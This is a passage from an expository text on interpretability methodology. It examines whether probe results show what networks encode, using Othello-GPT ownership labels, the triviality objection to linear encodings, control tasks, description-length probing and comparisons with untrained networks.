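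Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, repeated the comparison on an eight-layer network that they trained themselves. Accuracy for black and white stayed between 74.9 and 75.8 per cent in every layer, while accuracy for mine and yours rose from 90.8 per cent after the first layer to 99.5 per cent from the sixth onwards. Their mine/yours scores, which start after the first layer, match the last column of the table almost exactly, so the two black/white columns may start one step earlier than that column, before any layer has processed the moves. If so, the gap between 62.2 and 90.9 per cent in the top row exaggerates the effect of the new labels. This offset would not affect the comparison in later layers, where the scores barely change from one layer to the next.

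In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compares probe scores with a floor, which is the score that simple facts about the input are enough to predict. Garg argues that a score at or below this floor doesn't show that the network has worked anything out. Garg's linear probes on the released Othello-GPT scored 0.745 when the target was black or white, and 0.986 when it was mine or theirs. Knowing which squares players had placed discs on was enough to explain the black or white score. This agrees with the estimate above, in which a linear probe recognises empty squares and learns little about colour.

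### Moving a disc to the other side

To test whether the network uses the new variable, Nanda and colleagues changed the activations h at every layer by simple addition:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the direction that the linear probe learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and α sets the size of the change. Adding the "mine" direction should make the network predict moves as if the disc on that square belonged to the player about to move. The experiments used the same kind of benchmark as Li and colleagues, with 1,000 test cases, and also included removing discs from the board.

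| Average errors per position | No change | Gradient descent with the nonlinear probe | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a disc over | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

In his first, much rougher experiments, Nanda reversed the ownership coordinate after a single layer in a handful of positions, and sometimes had to adjust the strength or switch layers to make the change work. The newly legal moves usually scored lower than moves that had been legal from the start. The benchmark is better evidence because it averages over many cases that nobody picked by hand.

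The error counts alone aren't evidence for ownership over colour, since gradient descent on a black/white probe did almost as well as addition. But if the nonlinear probe calculates c = m·p, its gradient with respect to m is p, so the direction of the edit reverses automatically whenever the turn changes. A fixed "black" direction would be wrong for one of the players, because turning a white disc black means pushing towards "mine" when black is to move and towards "yours" when white is to move. Adding "mine" has the same meaning on every turn, and a single direction per square was enough.

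Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had turned over. These discs always belong to the player who has just moved, so they count as "yours" for the player about to move. Subtracting the "turned over" direction for one of them should therefore have an effect similar to giving the disc back. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. The effect was weaker than in the main experiment but in the predicted direction, and this label had played no part in the choice between colour and ownership.

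### What the rules require

The rules give another reason to expect the model to encode ownership. Legal moves depend only on which squares are empty and which discs belong to the player about to move. If someone turned over every disc and gave the move to the other player, every colour would change but the legal moves would not. In the notation above, c and p would both change sign while m stayed the same.

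Hazineh and colleagues argue for the new target on the grounds that a network that stored colour would have to combine it with the turn before finding legal moves. They also point out that people naturally think in terms of black and white because each person plays one colour throughout a game. Othello-GPT, however, predicts the moves of both players. The neuron that Nanda studied fits this account well, because it responds to the ownership pattern that makes a particular move legal.

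The attention patterns also fit this interpretation. In the third and fourth layers of Hazineh and colleagues' network, nearly every head attended mainly to earlier moves by either the player about to move or the opponent. This is weaker evidence, because the player who placed a disc may no longer own it. But it doesn't depend on any probe, and it suggests that the network processes moves relative to whose turn it is.

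### Where the network uses the board

Hazineh and colleagues used a different intervention and got more mixed results. They took two possible next moves in the same game, changed the activations after one so that the probe's output matched the board after the other, and measured how similar the network's outputs for the two moves became. They changed one layer at a time and averaged the results over 50 games. The intervention worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probe was most accurate there.

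Another network in the same study had only one layer. A linear probe could read much of the board from it, but changing the encoded board didn't change the network's moves in the expected way. Someone who chose a layer or a network by its probe score alone could therefore have picked one where the decoded board had no influence on the output.

Even in the original network, the board doesn't fully explain how the network predicts moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe gets the whole board right with the earliest at which the correct legal moves can be read out. From about move 30, the legal moves could often be read out at an earlier layer than the full board. Near the end of a game there are few empty squares and many of them are legal, so the network may have shortcuts that don't need the full board. Adding directions in late positions still reduced the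 average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, which shows that the network uses the board to some extent at this stage.

### Was the new target chosen after the fact?

A sceptic could say that researchers saw linear probes fail on black and white labels, changed the labels until a probe worked, and justified the change afterwards. This is partly true. Li and colleagues knew the rules of Othello and still chose colour as the target. Nanda and colleagues admit that ownership looks sensible "in hindsight", and present the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

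However, according to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted in advance that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear representation. Olah's prediction is good evidence that the search for a linear representation wasn't an excuse invented after the results. But as Nanda describes it, the prediction didn't include ownership, so it doesn't answer the sceptic's objection to the choice of labels.

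Selection on noise is very unlikely to explain the result. Nanda reports only a few alternatives, and the test set contained 1,000 games. If we count each game as a single case, the worst-case limit from the previous section gives at most a 5 per cent chance that the score of the best of a million targets is overstated by more than 9.2 percentage points. The gap between the two linear probes was about 24 points. Hazineh and colleagues then found the same gap in a network they had trained from scratch.

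It is harder to rule out that the new target would succeed on almost any network. Nanda and colleagues also tested an untrained network, but probes on it were only 34 to 37 per cent accurate. Always answering "empty" would score 53 per cent, and Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 71 to 73 per cent on an untrained network. Nanda and colleagues' low figure makes the trained network look better than a fair baseline would.

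Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes provide better, though indirect, evidence. If an untrained network contained ownership in a readable form, a nonlinear probe should have been able to combine it with the turn and recover the colours. The turn follows from a move's place in the sequence, which even random weights should preserve. Yet the nonlinear probe of the untrained network was wrong on at least 25 per cent of squares. Ownership therefore probably becomes readable through training, but measuring this directly with the new labels would be better.

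The change of labels is also too simple to do much of the network's calculation. Switching from colour to ownership swaps black and white on every other move, in the same way for all 64 squares, so it gives no information about who holds any particular square. The general objection that some target always makes an encoding linear therefore has less force here than it might for a more elaborate relabelling, which could do part of the calculation itself.

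Ordinary games are enough to distinguish ownership from colour, because the two labels agree on one player's turns and disagree on the other's. A label based on whether a move is odd or even is harder to distinguish from ownership. It matches whose turn it is in most positions, but differs when a player has no legal move and has to pass. Nanda excluded games with passes from his first analysis, and the later paper defines "mine" and "yours" by odd and even moves. Games with passes would show whether the network tracks the actual turn or only the move count.

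Most later work has taken ownership as its starting point. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating a board labelled in terms of mine and yours, then using it to predict legal moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the labels "current", "opponent" and "empty", and looks for structure shared by the directions for different squares. The labels have been useful, but neither project set out to test them against alternatives.

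Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, re-examined the broader claim that networks trained on Othello moves learn a model of the board. They criticised the earlier reliance on probes. Instead, they trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and tested whether the models' internal representations could be aligned with one another. They consider the results more direct evidence for the claim.

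Agreement between differently designed models suggests that the game shaped their representations, rather than some peculiarity of one network. It is less clear that they share a representation of the board, because all the models saw the same kind of move lists, and some of the similarity could come from simpler regularities, such as which squares players tend to fill early. The models in the alignment comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, a thousandth of the number Li and colleagues used. Yuan and Søgaard didn't compare ownership with colour, so their results support the claim that networks learn the board but don't favour either set of labels.

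## The objection that some target always makes an encoding linear

Relabelling the discs turned a failing linear probe for Othello into an almost perfect one. A sceptic can reply that a suitable relabelling always exists. Let z be a state, such as an agent's position, and suppose that the activations depend on it through some function g, so that h = g(z). Pick any list of weights w and define a new variable:

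T(z) = w·g(z)

T equals w·h by definition, so a linear probe for T can reach an R² of exactly 1 as long as T varies across states. This is true for any g, whether or not the network has been trained, and even if it has lost most of the information about z.

The usual definition of a linear feature doesn't exclude T. According to Barez and colleagues, a network represents a feature linearly if a fixed direction in the activations corresponds to it and a projection onto that direction detects it. For T, that direction is w. They distinguish a strong hypothesis, that linear features are the best representation of all concepts, from a weaker one, that they are the best representation of only some. If every function of the state counts as a concept, any network whose activations vary has some linear concepts, and the strong hypothesis fails for any network with many more states than activations.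 It fails because a weighted sum of d activations plus a constant has only d + 1 adjustable numbers, so it can't match every function on more than d + 1 states. Both hypotheses are therefore uninformative without a specification of which functions count as concepts.

### A perfect fit on 25 squares

Suppose an agent moves on a 5-by-5 grid. Let x be how many squares east of the centre it is and y how many squares north, so both run from −2 to 2. The network has two activations:

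h₁ = |x + y| and h₂ = |x − y|

Squares on opposite sides of the centre, such as (2, 1) and (−2, −1), produce the same activations. If the agent visits every square equally often, the best prediction of x or y from the activations is always 0, so no probe for either coordinate, linear or not, can have an R² above 0.

With weights 3 and 1, the target is T = 3|x + y| + |x − y|. A researcher who doesn't know these weights fits a linear probe to the first four squares in the table and tests it on the other three.

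| Square (x, y) | Use | h₁ | h₂ | T | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Fitting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Fitting | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | Fitting | 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| (−1, 2) | Fitting | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| (2, −2) | Testing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (−2, 0) | Testing | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| (5, −3) | Testing, larger grid | 2 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

The first three squares determine the probe's two weights and its constant, and the resulting probe fits all the other squares exactly. Testing on fresh examples can't reveal the problem because the equation T = w·h holds for every state. The probe gets a perfect score even on a held-out condition, the larger grid in the last row. The corrections for multiple testing don't help either, because the fit isn't due to chance.

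Testing T on an untrained network could be misleading. T is built from this network's g, so it would probably fit another network badly, making the first network look special. But the same method gives the untrained network a perfect target of its own. A fair comparison has to repeat the whole search on the untrained network, not just test the target the first search selected.

Some contrived targets also look like natural variables. With weights of ½ and ½, T is the larger of |x| and |y|, which is the number of moves a chess king needs to reach the square from the centre. Someone who found an R² of 1 for this target might well conclude that the network encodes distance from the centre.

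The risk is that a search through many formulas gradually approaches w·g, even though researchers don't normally write g into a target on purpose. The fit will usually be imperfect because activations also depend on things outside the chosen state, such as the order of earlier moves. But the search can still approach the average of w·h for each state, which may be enough for a high score.

### Older versions of the objection

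The mathematician Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, raised a very similar objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world, meaning the pattern of which things stand in some relation to which others. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. Newman argued that Russell's claim is nearly empty if we know nothing about the relation itself, because any collection with the right number of members has some relation that gives it the required structure. Likewise, every network has some target that it encodes linearly.

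Newman also considered the defence that only real relations count, not ones that someone invents by listing pairs. He took four objects, a, α, β and γ, and an invented relation that links a with each of the other three. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links the same pairs without listing them. The defender then has to separate important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no way to do that when we know only which things a relation links.

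Newman's objection is less of a problem for a probing researcher, because others can inspect the definition of every target. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) similarly answers that the objection applies to the bare claim that some relation exists, but that a match within a properly restricted set of relations is far from trivial.

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related claim about computation. He argued that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that steps from state to state by fixed rules. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument as follows. Over seven minutes, a rock's exact physical state never repeats, so we can call its states in successive minutes s₁ to s₇. If we count s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as A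 and the rest as B, the rock runs a machine that alternates between A and B.

Chalmers objects that this mapping describes only one run. To implement the machine, the rock would also have to make the right transitions in other circumstances and from states it never entered. Putnam's mapping would probably fail on another run, as an overfitted probe fails on fresh data. The contrived target T is harder to dismiss because it already holds for every state.

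Chalmers also found his first requirement too weak, because a system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set can meet that requirement for every automaton without inputs. He therefore turned to machines whose states have many parts, and required a separate physical region for each part. An artificial mapping can still meet the new requirement, but only if every region records the previous contents of all the others. With three parts, such a system would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps.

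The equivalent for probing is to test several variables together and check whether they change and interact as the task requires. That is much harder to fake than a single number, but it doesn't settle the objection. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a recent theorem about alignment maps, which match networks to algorithms, as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

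### Choosing the targets in advance

Fixing the list of candidates before looking at the activations can exclude contrived targets. If the list for the grid contains only x, y and their squares, T can't be selected. But a reasonable list might include the king's distance, which would score perfectly.

The list also has to be small. Suppose a researcher decides in advance to allow any polynomial in x and y with powers up to four in each. These polynomials combine 25 products of the form xⁱyʲ, and with free coefficients they can match any function on the 25 squares exactly. The family therefore contains T and every other possible target, so choosing it in advance rules nothing out. A useful check is to compare the number of adjustable coefficients with the number of distinct states in the data.

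But a very short list may leave out the variable the network uses. For example, a list of ways to write the colour of an Othello disc would not have included ownership.

### Charging for long definitions

A more flexible approach is to allow any target but penalize longer definitions. A target's description length is the number of bits needed to write its definition in a fixed language. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, each symbol takes 5 bits, so the target x takes 5 bits and the target 3|x + y| + |x − y|, which has twelve symbols, takes 60.

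The recipe T = w·g(z) quickly gets longer as the network grows. In an untrained network with 100 units that read x and y, each unit has two weights and a constant, and the target needs another weight per unit. That makes 400 numbers, or 3,200 bits at 8 bits each. On 25 squares, however, a researcher could list the value of T for every square in 200 bits, so the penalty is severe only when there are many states.

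A short definition is some evidence in a target's favour because few targets have one. There are 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, ways to label 25 squares yes or no, but only 1,023 strings shorter than 10 bits, so at most about one labelling in 32,800 can have a definition that short. If activations were arbitrary functions of the state, one of these labellings would be very unlikely to fit.

But activations aren't arbitrary, even without training. Kutluozen and colleagues found that a wide untrained network can leave its inputs linearly readable. Few targets have shorter definitions than the inputs. Penalizing long definitions rules out elaborate targets, but not easy ones that are linearly readable in almost any network. It also doesn't rule out the target T in the grid example, because that network's own formula is so short.

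### Requiring the target to matter

Suppose the agent's task is to return to the centre. From (2, 1) it should go west or south, and from (−2, −1) it should go east or north. T is 10 on both squares and the king's distance is 2 on both, so the agent can't work out which way to go from either quantity. A researcher who accepts only targets that help to determine the correct move would reject T and the king's distance.

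The definition of "matter" needs care, however. In its last step, a typical network computes a score for each possible output:

sᵢ = λᵢ·h + βᵢ

Here λᵢ is a list of weights and βᵢ is a constant. Suppose the target is the score the network gives to moving north. This score is exactly linear in the final activations of every such network, trained or not, and it directly affects which move the network makes. But it is another contrived target, with w set to λᵢ. The researcher therefore has to define relevance by which moves are correct, independently of what the network does.

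Interventions need a similar safeguard, because pushing the final activations in almost any direction changes the scores, even in an untrained network. Researchers have to derive the predicted change from the target's meaning, for example that the agent will now head west.

The requirement is too strict, however, when the question is only whether the activations contain a variable, not whether the network uses it.

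### Symmetries of the activations

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, approach the problem from the side of the probe. They consider two networks that produce identical output scores on every input. Let h and h* be their final activations, each with d numbers, and let Λ and Λ* be the tables of weights that turn them into scores. Leaving out the constants for now,

Λ*h* = Λh

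If Λ and Λ* both have rank d, and the activations vary in all d dimensions, we can undo Λ* and get h* = Mh for a single invertible matrix M. If we include constants, this becomes the affine transformation h* = Mh + b. The outputs therefore give no reason to prefer either coordinate system.

Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes shouldn't depend on this choice. For any probe in one system, some probe in the same family should give every input the same score in the other. They also want probes to be shallow, which they define as belonging to a finite-dimensional linear space of functions. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the only families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the polynomials of degree one.

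A quadratic probe can also use products of activations, which it needs to work out an Othello disc's colour from its owner and the turn. Lee and Kondor ran a similar test, probing for whether two variables, each −1 or +1, were equal. The linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 50.1 per cent and the quadratic probe 100 per cent.

Another test compared a full quadratic probe with a sparse one that could use only 50 chosen products. After a change of coordinates, the full probe could be converted exactly, without retraining. The sparse probe, still restricted to the same 50 positions, fell to an R² of −18.3. A probe that may use only a few neurons has the same weakness, because its success can depend on the coordinates.

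None of this excludes T, because Lee and Kondor deliberately leave the target open. If we replace the activations in the grid example with h₁′ = h₁ + h₂ and h₂′ = h₁ − h₂, then T = 2h₁′ + h₂′, which is still linear. T stays linear under every invertible affine transformation of the activations. Under the conditions of the theorem, any network with the same outputs will therefore encode this contrived target linearly too.

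We could apply the same demand to the targets. If the origin, axes and scale of the grid are all arbitrary, a finite-dimensional family of targets that doesn't depend on them must also consist of polynomials up to a fixed degree. This excludes T and the king's distance, because neither is a polynomial across an unlimited plane. But it also excludes the straight-line distance √(x² + y²), which a network might well encode. And the origin isn't arbitrary if the agent's task is to return to it.

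The choice of symmetry is therefore a substantive assumption. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, each with a different rule for which representations count as the same. Even for probes, Lee and Kondor's argument is exact only at the final layer. They note that earlier layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries.

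### Naming the target

The least demanding reply is to state what an encoding is linear in whenever we call it linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) argues that such claims are well defined only once we examine the model, the location of the activations, the definition of the feature and the dataset. For the grid, a researcher would then write that the two activations linearly encode 3|x + y| + |x − y| on 25 squares, rather than that the network represents position linearly. The more specific statement is true, and readers can see that it gives little information about position.

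Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar disclosure rule for causal claims about networks, under which researchers would state the assumptions their conclusions depend on. None of the ten papers they audited had a dedicated section on these assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so the audit doesn't measure how common the omission is, but it suggests authors won't necessarily disclose such things unprompted.

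Some target always makes an encoding linear, so a claim of linear encoding is empty unless it names the target. Naming the target doesn't help to choose between targets, though, because a network can linearly encode both T and the king's distance.

### Simplicity depends on the language

When several descriptions are accurate, researchers usually choose the simplest. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to show why this is difficult. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed before that time is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

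Whether grue is more complicated than green depends on which words we start with. The definition of grue mentions a time if we start with green and blue. But someone who grew up with grue and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define green as grue for objects observed before that time and bleen for the rest. "Black" and "mine" can be defined in terms of each other in the same way for an Othello disc, with whose turn it is in place of the time.

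Mathematics limits how much the language can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant C such that

|L₁(T) − L₂(T)| ≤ C

for every target T, where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of its shortest definitions in the two languages. The reason is that a program in one language can include a translator for the other, whose length doesn't depend on T. Suppose the shortest successful target for a trained network costs 60 bits and the shortest for an untrained one costs 3,200. If C is 500, switching languages can change the difference of 3,140 bits by at most 1,000, so the trained network keeps its advantage.

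Small differences in definition length can depend on which terms are basic. If horizontal and vertical velocity are basic, speed must be defined as √(vₓ² + vᵧ²). If speed s and direction θ are basic, horizontal velocity must be defined as s·cos θ. Each pair looks simpler by a few symbols when its own terms are basic, so the length of the definitions can't show which pair a video network uses. Joseph and colleagues were right to rely on the pattern across layers instead.

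## Control tasks: does the probe succeed on random labels too?

Even when the target is short and natural, a probe with enough weights can score highly by learning the task from its training examples, using the activations only to tell the examples apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this by also training them on random labels.

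They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in a sentence by 1,024 numbers, which depend on the surrounding words. The probes predicted each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags such as singular noun, plural noun and adjective. They trained the probes on nearly 40,000 sentences.

### A fixed random tag for every word

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. If "run" was assigned "adjective", it counted as an adjective in both "I run" and "a long run". They drew tags with the same frequencies as the real tags, so that guessing would work about equally well on the control task and the real one.

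One word's random tag gives no information about another's, so the probe must identify each word from its activations and have that word's tag stored in its weights. On words missing from the training sentences, it can do no better than chance. The task is still learnable because a word's tag never changes. If each occurrence had its own random tag, even a probe with unlimited memory would do no better than chance on new sentences.

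Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
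| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

All six probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the large nonlinear ones also get about 93 per cent of the random tags right. The large probe with one hidden layer has more than a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe, so its extra 0.1 points on the real tags may reflect its size rather than anything nonlinear in ELMo. Linear probes also memorize a good deal, getting 71 per cent of the random tags right. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, lowered the largest probe's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

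A high control score shows that a probe could have memorized the real task, but doesn't prove that it did, so Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive. They still present control tasks as the standard baseline, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies Hewitt and Liang's method unchanged.

Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies more on recognising individual words on the first layer, where words are easier to identify. Recognising words also works well on the real task, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

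The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe got 74.48 per cent of random tags right. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels rule out any contribution from the activations, because a network that clearly encodes which word it is processing makes the random tags easier to learn.

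### Should a probe be simple?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a simpler probe is better in itself. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a target T and the activations h:

I(T; h) = H(T) − H(T | h)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the target, in bits, before seeing the activations, and H(T | h) is the uncertainty after seeing them. A probe's average loss, measured in bits on unlimited data, can't be lower than H(T | h). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the target, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, a researcher should always use the most accurate probe, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalizing memorization, because knowing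 a language partly means remembering words.

They point out an awkward consequence of their definition. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations of a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then teach us only about the language, not the network. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. In English, BERT reduced the uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText reduced it to 0.39. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. They concede that ease of extraction may be what matters, but leave others to define it.

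In a target search, usually only ease of extraction matters. With Othello-GPT, for example, a perfect probe would score equally well on colour and ownership, so mutual information can't distinguish them and a restricted probe is needed. This is a better reason to use linear probes in a target search than the claim that simple probes measure information more accurately.

### Measuring effort in bits

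Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send for Bob to reconstruct every label. If they share a good probe, she needs few, because a label to which the probe gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to give it to him.

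The online code pays this cost indirectly. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next block. The sum runs over all blocks after the first. When the target has a simple relation to the activations, the probe becomes accurate after a few examples, and the remaining labels take few bits to encode. If the probe has to memorize the target, the number of bits per label stays high for longer.

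Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yⱼ | hⱼ)]

Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to get from α to β, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels y using weights drawn from β. Weights that don't need to be precise take fewer bits. The two codes gave similar results. The table shows the online code's results for ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

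| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Bits, real tags | Bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 | 302,000 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 | 515,000 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 | 717,000 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity was negative. But the random tags took 75 per cent more bits to encode than the real ones. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Researchers still use the method, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes.

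This description length is the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations, whereas the one in the previous section was the number needed to define the target. A target search can add the two. If the candidates come from a fixed list of K targets, specifying the selected one takes log₂ K bits, or about 6.6 bits for 100 targets.

This penalty also corrects for luck. Suppose the labels are independent of one another and of the activations, and that we know how common each label is. The chance that a code using the activations saves s bits or more, compared with the best code using only those frequencies, is at most 2⁻ˢ. For K such targets, the chance that any of them saves that much is at most K·2⁻ˢ. To keep this below 5 per cent, we require the target with the largest saving to save at least log₂ K + 4.3 bits, or about 11 bits for 100 targets. We compare savings rather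 than total code lengths because a yes/no target never needs more than about one bit per label, so total length would favor it over a target with 45 labels. With thousands of independent labels, 11 bits is a small saving, and a target that the probe has merely memorized may reach it.

### A control searched as hard as the real targets

Selectivity controls for the probe's capacity, but not for the number of targets tried. The researcher picks the best of many targets, then compares it with a single random control task. A fair comparison needs a full set of scrambled targets, from which the researcher also picks the best.

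Suppose an agent moves around a maze with 60 squares, and every target is some function of its square, such as the distance to the exit. A researcher could build the control like this:

1. Shuffle the 60 squares, so that each is paired with another one at random.
2. Give each square the target values of its partner, using the same pairing for every target in the family.
3. Repeat the whole search on these values, with the same layers and probe settings, and record the best score.
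4. Start again with a new shuffle, as often as the computing budget allows.

The scrambled family has as many targets as the real one, related to one another in the same way. Each square keeps one fixed value per target, so a probe can memorize it, just as a probe can memorize the label of each word in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. This makes the control stricter than the permutation test for the best score, which shuffles examples and leaves nothing to memorize.

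The entries in this example are invented probe accuracies for four yes/no targets. Each target is true on half of the squares, and the agent visits all squares equally often.

| Target | Real | Scramble 1 | Scramble 2 | Scramble 3 | Scramble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 70% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| B | 88% | 74% | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| C | 79% | 82% | 73% | 70% | 75% |
| D | 84% | 71% | 75% | 80% | 83% |
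| Best of four | 88% | 82% | 77% | 80% | 83% |

Target B scores highest, at 88 per cent. Its own scrambled versions average 73 per cent, which gives a selectivity of 15 points. But the best scores from each scramble average 80.5 per cent, so the fair margin is only 7.5 points. Half of the apparent advantage came from picking the best of four targets. None of the four scrambles reached 88 per cent, but four are too few for a low p-value.

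If the network has hundreds of activations, a linear probe may be able to memorize any values on 60 squares. The scrambled targets would then score close to 100 per cent, and a high score for the real ones would mean little. One solution is to train the probe on some squares and test it on others. What the probe learns from a scrambled target doesn't carry over to new squares, so the score drops to chance, while a real target can still score well if the probe has found a general rule.

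Shuffling the squares destroys the layout of the maze, so the probe will probably predict the real distance to the exit better than the scrambled versions whenever neighbouring squares have similar activations. That would show that the network reflects the layout, but not that the exit has any special role. A stricter control would use distances to randomly chosen squares. If the probe predicts these as well as the distance to the exit, the network may simply encode the agent's position.

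Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, repeats a search over layers, rather than targets, using random labels. The search comes from earlier attempts to detect whether a language model recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers had subtracted the average activations on ordinary prompts from those on prompts that announce a test, and used the resulting direction as a probe. They reported the score from the best layer, measured as the distance of the AUC from 0.5. Noël took a published set of 204 prompt pairs, randomly swapped the two labels within each pair, and again picked the best layer. Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, the average score with random labels was between 70 and 116 per cent of the published score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, equivalent to an AUC of 0.69, and the random-label average was 0.220 with one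 prompt format and 0.203 with the other.

This control doesn't cover the researcher's choice of wording. When Noël tried 36 pairs of wordings on four Qwen models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair. A researcher who picked the wording after seeing such results would have to repeat the selection in the control.

### Comparing with untrained networks

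Random labels can't show whether training made a target readable. Researchers test this with a random-network baseline, which repeats the analysis on a network with the same architecture but untrained weights. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent when the aim is to choose a probe. They aren't equivalent for testing the effect of training, because an untrained network can pass on a lot of real information from its input. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe got 96.3 per cent of the real tags right on an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's trained second layer.

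In an appendix, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. It trains probes on each of 100 networks with random weights, then calculates a p-value as in a permutation test, with the random networks in place of the shuffles.

They first tested whether BERT's activations reveal if a film review is positive, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. The margin over the random networks was larger in the later layers, so a larger test might have found a significant difference. In a part-of-speech test on 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common tag.

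The third experiment tested whether a linear probe on Pythia-160m, a small language model, could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The random networks kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing (Z ≈ 100). But those vectors are the same in the trained and random networks, so at that layer the trained network has no advantage. By the last layer, R² had dropped to about 0.38 in the random networks, and the trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than theirs. The trained layers therefore contribute something, but much of the geographical information was already in the word vectors. A Z of 25 doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in R², because the random networks' scores may differ very little from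 one another.

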